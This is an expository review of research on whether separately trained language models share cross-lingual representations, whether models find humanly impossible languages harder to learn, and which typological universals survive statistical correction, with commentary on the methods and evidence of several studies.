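Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese Wikipedia text in an early study of this kind, *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*. A rotation of one model's representations, fitted to one set of translated sentences, also brought other sentences close to their translations. By CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, the separate models were only slightly less alike than two languages inside one bilingual model. The difference was smaller for more distant languages, so training on English and Chinese together made their representations only a little more alike.

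Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, extended the comparison to models that continue a text. They used the Goldfish models, which are small monolingual models with the same architecture, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese. Each has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. English made up at most 0.1% of the lines sampled from the other languages' training text.

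Zhou and colleagues represented each sentence by averaging the model's states over its tokens, giving later tokens more weight because the model has processed more of the sentence by then. They compared all 36 pairs of languages on FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. For the shuffled control, they paired the same sentences with the wrong translations.

| Last-layer CKA on FLORES | Matched translations | Shuffled translations |
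|---|---|---|
| Goldfish models, whole sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Goldfish models, individual words in context | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five larger models, whole sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Three other collections of translations gave similar results. The matched score rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. English also aligned well with Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic, which belong to four different families. Their matched scores were 0.39 to 0.58 above the shuffled ones.

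The five larger models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and come from different research groups, so the similarity is unlikely to be a quirk of the Goldfish design. But it is less certain that each larger model was trained on only one language. Zhou and colleagues checked only the Goldfish training text for foreign material, and the developers of Minerva, the Italian model, describe it as a model of Italian and English.

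CKA shows that some similarity exists but doesn't map one model's representations onto the other's. Zhou and colleagues therefore fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair of Goldfish models on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 more. After the rotation, the nearest sentence in the other model was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. When they added the 4,000 training sentences to the candidates, the rate fell to 77.5%.

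More flexible mappings, which could also stretch or bend the space, got closer to the target states on average but found the right translation less often, about 81% of the time. The sentences apparently have much the same relative positions in both models, and stretching distorts those positions.

The match is still far from exact. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic, the error left after the rotation was 79% to 93% as large as the target states, even in the layer where retrieval worked best. Zhou and colleagues found that most of this error lies in directions where the target model's states vary little, and argue that it has little effect on what the model does. That seems right for finding translations, but a grammatical distinction such as number could easily lie in one of these minor directions, because making a noun plural changes a sentence's content much less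 than changing its topic does.

### Moving a fact from one model to another

Two models could arrange sentences alike but use the arrangement differently. To test whether they do, Zhou and colleagues patched states between models. They give the English model "The capital of France is", record its state at "France", rotate that state, and insert it into the German model at "Italien" in "Die Hauptstadt von Italien ist". If the German model can use the English state, "Paris" should become a more likely answer.

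Thirty countries give 870 such combinations for each target language. The intervention raised the probability of the donor country's capital in 66% to 85% of cases across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Inserting a state from the target model itself did so in 76% to 98% of cases, which serves as a practical ceiling. Random states with the same overall statistics came close to the 50% expected by chance, and English states without the rotation did worse than chance.

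Zhou and colleagues had fitted the rotation to averages over whole sentences, but here it had to work on a single word in the middle of a prompt. They also reused it, without refitting, for other kinds of fact. The table gives the English-to-German success rates for the four largest sets.

| Fact | State from the German model | Rotated English state | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
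| Country of a city | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| City of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |

For capitals, the rate here is 79.7% instead of 85% because the researchers began patching at a fixed layer. In the main experiment, they chose the layer that worked best for each language. For continents, random states almost always made the donor's continent less likely, so 50% isn't always the right baseline.

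Zhou and colleagues describe the patch as flipping the German model's prediction, but they count any increase in the probability of the donor's answer, even from 1% to 2%. A stricter measure would be whether "Paris" gained more than "Rom". They applied this stricter measure to one of the more flexible mappings and rejected that mapping because it had raised both capitals, often the original one more. The published rates for the rotation use the lenient measure. They are good evidence that information about France reaches the German model, but they don't measure how often the model would answer "Paris".

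### What joint training adds

If separate models are already this similar, training on several languages at once must add something besides similarity. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, distinguish similarity, where two languages' representations have the same shape, from alignment, where the shapes also have the same orientation. A probe trained on one language works on the other only if the two are aligned.

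Researchers have studied this question with artificial languages. Each sentence begins as one abstract symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with two others, which produces a sentence of 16 words. Two languages share the rules for the early rounds but use different rules and symbols in the later ones, so a sentence in one language can have the same abstract structure as a sentence in the other without sharing any words. Such pairs count as translations. Models trained separately on the two languages represented translations similarly, especially in their middle layers.

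When one model learned both languages, the shapes were also similar, but a probe trained on the first language largely failed on the second, however much text the model had seen. The probe began to work when Doshi and colleagues added sentences that mix the two languages to the model's training text, and the model needed more text when these sentences were rarer. This fits Kallini and colleagues' finding that models trained to continue text hardly transferred between languages when the languages shared no tokens.

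Sharing parameters can also link the languages. In one of Wu and colleagues' bilingual models, each language had its own word representations and its own copies of the first six layers, and the languages shared only the last two. After training on the task in English, the model's accuracy on XNLI in Chinese was 34.4%, about chance, compared with 68.3% when the languages shared all the layers.

Some of the sharing inside multilingual models is therefore probably not caused by engineering choices. Those choices may determine whether a model represents something along the same direction in English and Spanish, but the similar shape that makes a common direction possible would arise anyway.

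### Why similar languages align better

All the evidence so far could be about meaning. Translated sentences have the same meaning by design, and knowing that Paris is the capital of France is not knowledge of grammar. The strongest hint of grammatical similarity in Zhou and colleagues' results is that models align better when their languages have similar syntax. The researchers correlated the CKA score of each of the 36 pairs with several measures of how different the languages are, and with how badly the two models predict text.

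| Predictor of alignment | Rank correlation with CKA |
|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | −0.64 |
| Geographic distance | −0.44 |
| The models' average prediction error | −0.43 |
| Distance in the family tree | −0.37 |
| Difference in speech sounds | −0.12 (not significant) |

One could take this as evidence that the models converge in grammar. The order of subject, verb and object seems to matter, which it shouldn't if the models represented only meaning. The representations presumably contain grammatical structure, then, and they are more alike when the languages have similar grammars.

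But, as in the study by Boguraev and colleagues, syntactic distance is correlated with other kinds of distance, and Zhou and colleagues did not try to separate them. French and English speakers, for example, are also neighbours and have long written about the same events. Translators can also stay closer to the original when the two languages are similar, so the translations may match better in meaning. The averaging method could also contribute, because it gives the most weight to the end of the sentence, where Japanese has its verb and English often has its object. Different parts of the same message therefore count most in each language's average.

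Doshi and colleagues' experiment with artificial languages shows that a distance effect can arise without convergence in the parts of grammar that differ. The more upper-level rules two languages shared, the more similar their models became, even though the languages shared no lower-level rules. Doshi and colleagues interpret the upper levels as meaning and the lower levels as vocabulary and surface syntax. The experiment doesn't require this interpretation, because the upper levels are also rules for building sentences, and a linguist could just as well call them abstract syntax.

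The 36 pairs also amount to fewer than 36 independent observations, because they come from only nine languages. Correcting for this kind of overlap can remove a result's statistical significance, as it did in *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026). Rahbar derived a direction for grammatical agreement in each of 17 languages in XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, and used it to push the model towards grammatical sentences in the other 16. The effect seemed to weaken with typological distance when the 272 ordered pairs were treated as independent (p = 0.0006), but not when the 17 languages were the units of analysis (p = 0.155). However, another of Rahbar's results, that probes for agreement transfer less well between distant languages, remained significant after the same correction, so Zhou and colleagues' correlation might too.

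Rahbar also found that the probes worked less well in the more unusual languages to begin with. For Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic they were no better than guessing, so poor transfer from these languages is little evidence about distance. Zhou and colleagues partly address the equivalent problem by accounting for how well each model had learned its language, and syntactic distance still improved the prediction of CKA.

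Even if syntax causes the correlation, it is poor evidence for a common grammar, because a common grammar should make distant languages align as well as close ones. The most plausible explanation of the results so far is that shared meaning accounts for much of the alignment and syntax for a smaller part, which nobody has yet isolated.

### Listeners to the same story

Neuroscientists have found a similar pattern in people. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language: 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. The researchers divided the audiobook, which lasts about 100 minutes, into 1,649 sentences that correspond across the three versions.

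They first compared three monolingual BERT models, one per language. After fitting a rotation on half of the sentences, they correlated the rotated states with the other model's states on the remaining half. The average correlation was 0.115 higher than for untrained models, and this difference rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers. These figures aren't comparable to the CKA of 0.78, because the researchers correlated each of the 768 numbers in a state separately and subtracted a baseline. Both studies find some convergence, but a high CKA score doesn't mean the states nearly coincide.

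Zada and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the activity at each point in a listener's brain from the states of the BERT model for that listener's language. They fitted it on eight of the nine parts of the story and tested it on the ninth. Then they compared the predictions for an English listener with the average activity of the Chinese and French listeners at the same sentence, after removing the effects of loudness, speaking rate and head movement.

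In most brain areas where the predictions worked within one language, they also worked for the other languages. The maps of accuracy within and across languages had a correlation of 0.974, so the same areas were well predicted in both cases. This figure doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were. Accuracy was somewhat lower across languages, particularly in areas that process the sounds of speech.

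This part of the study doesn't depend on any similarity between the language models. The prediction for French listeners came from running the English model on the English text, so the result is evidence that English and French listeners respond alike to the same story. A sentence about a sheep or a sunset could produce similar activity in all three groups without any similarity in how their brains handle grammar.

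Zada and colleagues conclude that the brains and models share a conceptual space, which they attribute to people learning and using language in a common world. They add that their findings "do not provide support for the notion of universal properties of language", since languages differ so much in sounds, grammar and even meaning. That is fair, but the findings are not evidence against universals either. The researchers averaged activity over whole sentences of one professionally translated children's book, so they could hardly have detected a grammatical universal if there was one. Their case for the diversity of languages comes from earlier work in linguistics, not from the scans.

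A later study, *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), supports the emphasis on meaning. It analysed brain activity from 227 people, including the same 112 listeners. Events in the story that produced very different activity from one another in speakers of one language also tended to do so in speakers of the others. The directions in brain activity that separate concrete from abstract content, and social from non-social content, were roughly parallel across languages. A decoder trained on Chinese listeners could identify which passage French speakers in a separate group were hearing better than an untrained decoder could. The similarity between languages was greatest in brain areas that combine many kinds of information and least in areas for sensation and movement.

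### Looking for grammar alone

Issam and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored shared structures in independently trained models. There is little direct evidence on grammar, and the best comes from Wu and colleagues. They trained a parser, which recovers sentence trees, on top of the English BERT model, then gave it rotated states from a model of another language. They did the same with a program that finds names of people and places, and compared both results with those of a bilingual model.

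The separate models fell further behind the bilingual one in recognizing names than in parsing sentences, and in parsing French they didn't fall behind at all. Wu and colleagues suggest that syntactic information may be easier to align than information about particular names. Part of the contrast could be a floor effect. After training in English, even the bilingual model placed and labelled only 28.8% of the links in Chinese sentences correctly, so the separate models' scores couldn't fall much lower. A floor effect doesn't explain the French result, since the bilingual model scored 73.2%. But a parser can get many links right by distinguishing words for things from words for actions, so some of its success may still come from meaning.

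Zhang and colleagues compared mechanisms in an English model, GPT-2 small, and a Chinese model, CPM, which have the same architecture. They used the same task as for BLOOM-560M, in which Susan gives someone a drink and the model has to supply Mary's name. Both models do this in the same steps. Some attention heads detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress attention to that name, and a third group copies the remaining one. The models differ slightly. For example, GPT-2 has heads that lower the score of the names, while CPM has a different kind of head that lowers the score of the repeated name.

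Two models trained on unrelated languages can evidently learn nearly the same procedure. This procedure finds the name that has occurred only once, without using the grammatical roles of subject and object. That is useful in any text that names several people, so the result may reflect how these networks learn to copy more than it reflects English or Chinese grammar.

A proper test for shared grammar would hold meaning constant or remove it. A researcher could take English sentences of many kinds and pair each with a German sentence that has the same structure but an unrelated meaning. For example, "The keys that she lost are old" could be paired with a German sentence about dogs that he bought. If CKA is higher for these pairs than for shuffled ones, the models share something besides content. Both sets of pairs would need to be equally similar in length and punctuation, which could otherwise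 produce the same result.

Invented words allow a stricter test. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes replacing real words in test sentences with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing, without changing the sentence tree. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to an entire training collection. It shuffles nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among the sentences, but replaces plural nouns only with plural nouns and past-tense verbs only with past-tense verbs. This preserves grammatical agreement, but "key" no longer tends to appear near "lock". If an English model and a German model trained on such text still represented sentences of the same structure in similar ways, the similarity couldn't be explained by both languages describing the same world.

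Neither test would show that a model uses the common structure. A researcher could test this by adapting the method of Boguraev and colleagues, who learned a direction for grammatical number in one language and tested it in another within a single multilingual model. With separate models, the researcher would first have to apply the rotation to the direction. The experiment would succeed if the rotated number direction from the English model made the Spanish model switch from "está" to "están", and a random direction of the same size did not.

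Grammatical gender would separate grammar from meaning better than number does, because number carries the meaning "more than one" and gender is largely arbitrary for objects. "Table", for example, is feminine in French ("la table") and masculine in German ("der Tisch"). A researcher could learn a gender direction from French nouns for objects, rotate it into the German model, and see whether German articles and adjectives change to the feminine form. If number transfers and gender doesn't, the models probably represent grammar alike only where it follows meaning.

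A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. Zhou and colleagues fitted their rotation to whole translated sentences, so it mainly lines up large differences in content and might miss a small grammatical direction that both models have. The researcher would therefore also need to fit a rotation to grammatical contrasts, such as singular and plural versions of the same sentences, and test it on constructions not used in the fitting.

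## Do language models find humanly impossible languages harder to learn?

Universal grammar is a claim about both which languages children can acquire and which they can't. Language models became part of the debate over the second group in March 2023, when Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull published an essay in the New York Times, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They argued that universal grammar limits what people can learn, while programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Bowers and Mitchell (2025) note in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that this passage in the online essay linked to a single experiment, which they had published themselves in 2020.

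The argument assumes that a theory of language learning has to explain why people learn some grammars and never others. If a model learns English well but learns a scrambled English just as well, its success with English can't come from the bias that children supposedly have, because that bias would have made the scrambled version harder to learn. On this view, the model is a general pattern learner that happened to be trained on English, and studying it reveals nothing about why human languages are the way they are.

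If a network with no built-in grammar instead had trouble learning impossible languages, linguists would have less need to assume an innate grammar to explain why nobody speaks them, as Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) point out in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*.

A typical impossible rule depends on counting words. English puts "not" after the auxiliary verb that follows the subject, as in "The boy is not singing" and "The boy in the red coat is not singing". To apply this rule, a speaker has to treat "the boy in the red coat" as one phrase. An invented version of English might instead put "not" after the third word. The short sentence would stay the same, but the long one would become "The boy in not the red coat is singing". The counting rule is easier to state, and a program could apply it without any grammatical information, but linguists generally hold that no human language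 works this way.

### Perplexity and learning curves

Researchers usually measure how well a model has learned a language by its perplexity. This is the penalty used in training, −log p, averaged over the tokens of a test text and converted back from a logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₙ) / n).

If the model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

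To test whether an impossible language is harder to learn, researchers train one model on English and another, with the same settings, on English altered to make it an impossible language. They then compare the models' learning curves, which show how perplexity on unseen text falls as training continues. If the curve for the altered English stays higher, they count that language as harder to learn.

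This comparison is fair only if both languages are equally predictable in principle. Rearranging sentences by a reversible rule adds no information, so a perfect learner would reach the same perplexity as on English. Random shuffling adds information because the learner must also guess the word order. Five different words can come in 120 orders, which can raise perplexity by a factor of up to 2.6 (the fifth root of 120), however good the learner is. High perplexity on randomly shuffled text is therefore not evidence of a human-like bias.

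### From recurrent networks to GPT-2

In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained recurrent networks, an older type of model, on unnatural text such as partly reversed English sentences. The networks still reached high accuracy on subject-verb agreement by the end of training, but that doesn't show that they learned the unnatural text as quickly as ordinary English.

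In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) compared whole learning curves. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a little over 100 million parameters, on about 100 million words meant to approximate the language available to an English-speaking child. They altered the text in several ways and trained five models on each version.

| Change to each English sentence | Perplexity compared with the English baseline |
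|---|---|
| New random order every time | Highest of all |
| Scrambled order that depends only on the sentence's length | Second highest |
| Fixed scramble within groups of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Closer to English the smaller the group |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd-numbered ones | Fairly close to English |
| Whole sentence reversed | Slightly higher |
| Sentence reversed from a random, marked point | Slightly higher |
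| Marker for the verb's number placed four tokens or four words after the verb | Barely higher |

For the last three changes, the baseline was English with the same kind of marker added, because an extra marker affects perplexity by itself. In the baseline for the counting rules, the marker came directly after the verb.

Average perplexity is not very sensitive to a counting rule, which affects only a token or two per sentence, so Kallini and colleagues also looked at the probability of the marker itself. GPT-2 predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb. It learned both counting rules less well, but learned the one that counts tokens better than the one that counts words. This is odd by human standards, because counting tokens can put the marker inside a word. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so in "He clean his very messy bookshelf" the marker lands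 inside the last word.

They also used activation patching, copying activity from plural sentences into singular ones, to trace how the subject's number reached the marker. For the natural rule and both counting rules, the predicted marker changed when they copied activity at the subject in early layers or just before the marker in later ones. The models used the same solution for all three rules, but learned it sooner for the natural rule.

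Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is biased towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Most of their changes move such words apart. People may share this bias, since they also process sentences word by word, but it isn't a bias towards phrase structure.

### Does the comparison test phrase structure?

Hunter (2025) makes this objection in the title of a reply, *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*. A constituent is a group of words that functions as a unit, such as "his very messy bookshelf". The baseline rule puts the marker directly after the verb and does not use constituents. It is also a kind of counting rule, with a count of zero. The experiment therefore compares a distance of zero with a distance of four, and a learner that does not represent phrases could still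 do better with the shorter distance.

A better test would compare a rule that puts the marker after the verb's object with one that puts it after the fourth word following the verb. In "He clean his very messy bookshelf", both rules put the marker at the end. In "He clean his bookshelf on Sundays", the phrase rule puts it after "bookshelf" and the counting rule after "Sundays". Researchers could choose the text so that the average distance between verb and marker is the same for both rules. If the phrase rule were still easier to learn, distance couldn't be the reason. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, welcome Hunter's proposals for new language pairs that address this issue.

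Hunter's objection leaves the finding about locality intact. It counts against the further conclusion that GPT-2 separates possible from impossible languages where linguists do.

Some of the other changes are also poor tests of universal grammar. Reversing a whole sentence keeps each phrase together, and in the recent version of Chomsky's theory the core of grammar has no word order. Kallini and colleagues acknowledge that reversed English may look like a plausible language syntactically, although it would disrupt relations such as the one between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. The ease of learning reversed English is therefore weak evidence that models lack the human bias. The scrambles that depend on sentence length have the opposite problem. Bowers and Mitchell describe them as a different random language for each length, which any learner should find hard. The partial reversals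 and the counting rules are therefore the most informative cases, and GPT-2's difficulty with them was small.

### Why do studies of other languages disagree?

A bias that favours real languages should appear in languages other than English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained models on languages from several families and on impossible versions of them. The models tended to learn a real language better than its own impossible versions, but did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have some human-like biases but are not fully aligned with people.

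Ziv and colleagues found no systematic difference in how easily GPT-2 learned real and impossible languages. They trained it on English, Danish, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. They then compared each real language with each of its altered versions, 54 pairs in all, by averaging the difference between the two learning curves. The real language was easier in 28 pairs, when chance would give 27 (p = 0.892). The two curves were often nearly identical.

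The total combines changes that had very different effects. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, while reversing the whole sentence and swapping the first and third tokens each did so for only two. The result for the first and third tokens is hard to interpret because the swap leaves most of a long sentence unchanged, so average perplexity can hardly change. The binomial test also doesn't account for the size of each difference, so a tiny advantage for the altered language in one comparison cancels out a large disadvantage in another.

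Kallini and colleagues and Ziv and colleagues both trained GPT-2 for 3,000 steps and added markers to their baselines in similar ways, but their experiments differed in several other respects.

| | English experiment | Nine-language experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | About 100 million words, chosen to resemble a child's input | 90 million tokens of Wikipedia per language |
| Tokens | Word pieces | Whole words |
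| Counting rule | Marker for singular or plural, four tokens or words after certain verbs | Uniform marker, three tokens after every verb |
| Start of training | Learning rate rises gradually over 300 steps | No gradual rise |
| Models per language version | 5 | Apparently 1 |
| Time per model | About 24 hours | About 1 hour |

Differences in tokenization could explain much of the conflict between these studies. When a model splits words into pieces, reversing a sentence also reverses the pieces within each word, so "bookshelf" becomes "lf", "he", "books", whereas reversing whole-word tokens leaves every word intact. Part of the difficulty that Kallini and colleagues found in GPT-2 may therefore come from words whose pieces are out of order. Yang and colleagues, who found some separation between possible and impossible languages, also used pretrained tokenizers rather than whole-word tokens.

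The counting rules also set a different task in each experiment. In the English experiment, GPT-2 had to remember whether the subject was singular or plural until it reached the marker, while in the nine-language experiment it only had to remember that there had been a verb.

The gradual rise in the learning rate is a less likely explanation, because Kallini and colleagues tried two slower rises and got the same ranking of languages, though they did not try training without a gradual rise. The difference in running time is harder to dismiss. The two groups used broadly similar hardware, so the models in the nine-language experiment may have processed much less text in their 3,000 steps. With only one model per version, some of the small differences between curves could also be due to chance.

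Ziv and colleagues mention several of these differences themselves, and reasonably reply that a measure of what humans can learn shouldn't depend on such technical choices. Results for fully reversed English show how much the choices matter. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder for models to learn than English, while Ziv and colleagues found it easier. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), Wang and Ma found it much harder, with a training loss up to 2.25 times as high. However, they trained only one model per condition and used simple generated sentences in one of their two experiments.

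Ziv and colleagues also compared the languages with one another. Russian, Italian and their altered versions had higher perplexity than every altered version of the other languages. If perplexity predicted which languages can exist, real Russian should not have higher perplexity than scrambled English. But perplexity isn't really comparable between languages, because it depends on how many different word forms a language has and on what its Wikipedia articles are about. Comparing each language with its own altered versions avoids this problem.

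Leivada and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their paper's title, *Large language model probabilities cannot distinguish between possible and impossible language*. Probability is an unreliable guide to grammar when the sentences being compared use different words. In an example from Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, but the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵, because its words are rarer. Comparing learning curves largely avoids this problem because both languages use the same words, but the curves still reflect everything else that makes text predictable as well as grammar.

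### Larger models and other measures

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues tested larger models on similar changes to English. The table shows how much higher the models' perplexity was on each changed version than on the matching baseline.

| Change | GPT-2 (114 million parameters) | Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
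| New random order every time | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Scrambled order that depends on length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Full reversal | 1.1% | −0.5% | not reported |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

The larger models had less difficulty, except with random shuffling, and the largest had almost none with the counting rule. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the text still conveys its meaning. This is closer to Chomsky's position than to Kallini's. Random shuffling is different because no amount of learning can recover the lost order. A model that is better at using English word order may also lose more when the order becomes random.

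However, the Llama and Qwen models that Jia and colleagues used had already learned English from enormous amounts of text before further training taught them the altered version. This is more like solving a puzzle, which Chomsky always allowed people might manage, than like learning a first language. The columns also differ in more than model size. Within the Qwen family, the extra perplexity from the counting rule fell only from 2.2% to 1.2% as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so most of the contrast with GPT-2 must have other causes, such as the earlier training. Training a large model from scratch on altered text would be a much better test.

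The type of network may matter as well as its size. Wang and Ma compared GPT-2 with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, and found that the LSTMs showed little difference between real and impossible English. If this holds up with more than one model per condition, it could help reconcile Mitchell and Bowers's early result with the later ones. One of Wang and Ma's impossible rules placed a negation according to whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2 had more trouble with this rule than with ordinary English on the simple generated sentences, but almost none on more natural text. Futrell and Mahowald would expect some difficulty, since networks like GPT-2 are slow to learn rules whose result changes with every added word.

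Perplexity may also fail to capture the difficulties that matter most. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on impossible versions of English. When the models had to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, they did only gradually worse as the language became less natural. But when they had to write sentences, they produced far fewer good long ones. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that impossible languages might be absent because speakers couldn't pass them on, even if a learner could recognise their sentences. This would be a problem of use and transmission, which the argument about learning curves doesn't address.

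### Can people learn impossible languages?

The argument against language models depends on a contrast with people, so it needs evidence that people have trouble with impossible rules. Futrell and Mahowald found little such evidence. They consider the studies by Smith and colleagues (1993) and Musso and colleagues (2003) the two most relevant.

Smith and colleagues studied a man with an exceptional gift for languages who lived in a mental health facility, and compared him with four linguistics undergraduates. They taught the man and the students invented languages with three supposedly impossible features: word order that signalled negation and tense, an unnatural agreement pattern, and an emphatic marker whose position depended on counting words. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Smith and colleagues did not report the results systematically, but the man seems to have learned the first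 two features and failed to learn the counting rule. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one very unusual person.

Musso and colleagues taught German speakers either real rules of Italian and Japanese or invented ones, such as placing a negation marker after the third morpheme (a word or a meaningful part of one). People learned both kinds of rule equally accurately. But in brain scans, the real rules activated the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes part of Broca's area and which many researchers associate with grammar, while the invented rules activated other areas.

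*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) treats these scans and later work on invented languages as convergent evidence that the brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald are more doubtful, because Musso and colleagues tested few people and few languages. All the participants already spoke a language with ordinary phrase structure, so the different brain activity might only reflect their lack of practice with counting rules. Researchers also still disagree about where the brain processes syntax.

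If the scans are right, people learn natural and counting rules differently, even though they reach the same accuracy on both. The closest comparison in a model is the experiment that traced the subject's number through GPT-2 and found the same route for both kinds of rule. This supports Chomsky's side better than the learning curves do. But the scans and the tracing are both coarse, and the GPT-2 experiment could have missed differences in how the model determined where to put the marker.

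The evidence about patterns that are merely rare is better. *A promise of LLMs*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, reports that children dramatically change invented languages that violate common patterns, and that the preference for natural languages seems weaker in models than in people. These experiments mainly concern implausible word orders. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues found in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2026) that models also learn such orders more slowly. The decisive experiment, raising a child with only an impossible language, would be deeply unethical.

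### Are the models refuted, or useful as tools?

Bowers and Mitchell argue that the experiments refute language models as models of human language. They put more weight on the impossible languages that models learn easily than on those that models learn poorly. Every learner does badly on some kinds of data, so a model's trouble with randomly scrambled text is unsurprising. But if a model can learn a language that people can't, it doesn't accurately represent human learning. They add that models need vastly more text than children do, as expected of a learner without the human bias.

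In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald reply that this misdescribes the English experiment. Bowers and Mitchell say it found only two impossible languages harder than English, but all of them were. Still, Bowers and Mitchell are right that several differences were small, including those for the counting rules, which matter most to the argument.

Futrell and Mahowald also argue that a model can be informative even if it can learn impossible languages. They point out that Musso's participants learned the impossible Italian about as well as the real Italian, so people might be able to learn such languages too. In their view, a model can have biases that suit human language, such as a preference for information locality, and still be able to learn other things.

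Kallini and Potts propose using language models to study the boundary between possible and impossible languages. Researchers would begin with clear examples of both, train models on matched pairs, and work out which biases explain the results. They would then state how each bias might correspond to something in people, redesign the models to separate the languages better, and repeat the process. One redesign could weaken current models' almost perfect recall of long stretches of text, which might strengthen their preference for locality and make them more like people.

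This partly answers Bowers and Mitchell, because an inaccurate model of people can still show which biases are sufficient to produce a pattern. The weak point is the initial list of impossible languages, because if researchers keep adjusting a model until it matches the list, the match is no evidence that the list is right. Kallini and Potts hope that models could eventually help classify uncertain cases, but for this the models would have to predict human results that nobody had used to design them. There are currently too few human experiments to provide many such tests.

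### Why shared features don't settle the question

A learning curve shows how easily a model learns a language. It doesn't show whether a model that has learned two languages uses the same features to process both, and finding shared features doesn't show how easily the model learned either language.

In most of the experiments, GPT-2 learned reversed English almost as well as ordinary English, but Dufter and Schütze's tiny BERT hardly aligned English with its reversed copy. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ, but it suggests that a language can be easy to learn and still share little with English inside a model.

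The counting rules suggest that the reverse is possible. GPT-2 learned them more slowly than the natural rule but tracked the subject's number in the same way. Each model learned only one version of English, so this result doesn't show a shared feature. A researcher could test for one by training a single model on ordinary English and on a version of Spanish in which the number marker comes four words after the verb. If intervening on the model's direction for plural subjects in English also changed the late marker in Spanish, the model would be using the same grammatical feature for a human language and a supposedly impossible one. Finding the same feature in English and real Spanish would then not be evidence that the model has learned what makes a language humanly possible.

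## Which typological universals hold up, and can language models help to explain them?

Language models can help to explain a typological universal only if it exists, and linguists disagree about how many do. *The Myth of Language Universals* (Evans and Levinson, 2009) rejected absolute universals of every kind. According to *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025), Evans and Levinson emphasised how diverse languages are and how many constraints interact behind any non-trivial generalisation about grammar. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition replied that Evans and Levinson had compared languages only on the surface, while the universals of Chomskyan theory concern a deeper level of analysis. If so, the typologists' method of comparing the recorded properties of languages cannot by itself confirm or refute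 those universals.

Two years later, Dunn, Greenhill and colleagues (2011) challenged statistical universals in *Evolved structure of language shows lineage-specific trends in word-order universals*, which studied how word order evolved along the family trees of languages. They found that only a few word-order features change together, and that most links between features hold only in particular language families. They concluded that a language's word order depends mainly on cultural evolution, and that the language's present state limits how it can change next. If they are right, a theory of learning has few worldwide patterns left to explain.

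### Which patterns survive a correction for history?

Related languages are not independent evidence for a pattern. Verkerk and colleagues, who include two of Dunn's co-authors, tried to correct for this with a much larger sample. They used Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical properties for 2,430 languages. From an archive of over 2,000 proposed universals, they took those of the form "if a language has X, it also has Y" that they could test with Grambank. After splitting the complicated ones into simple implications, they had 191. They typically tested each one on about 1,700 languages.

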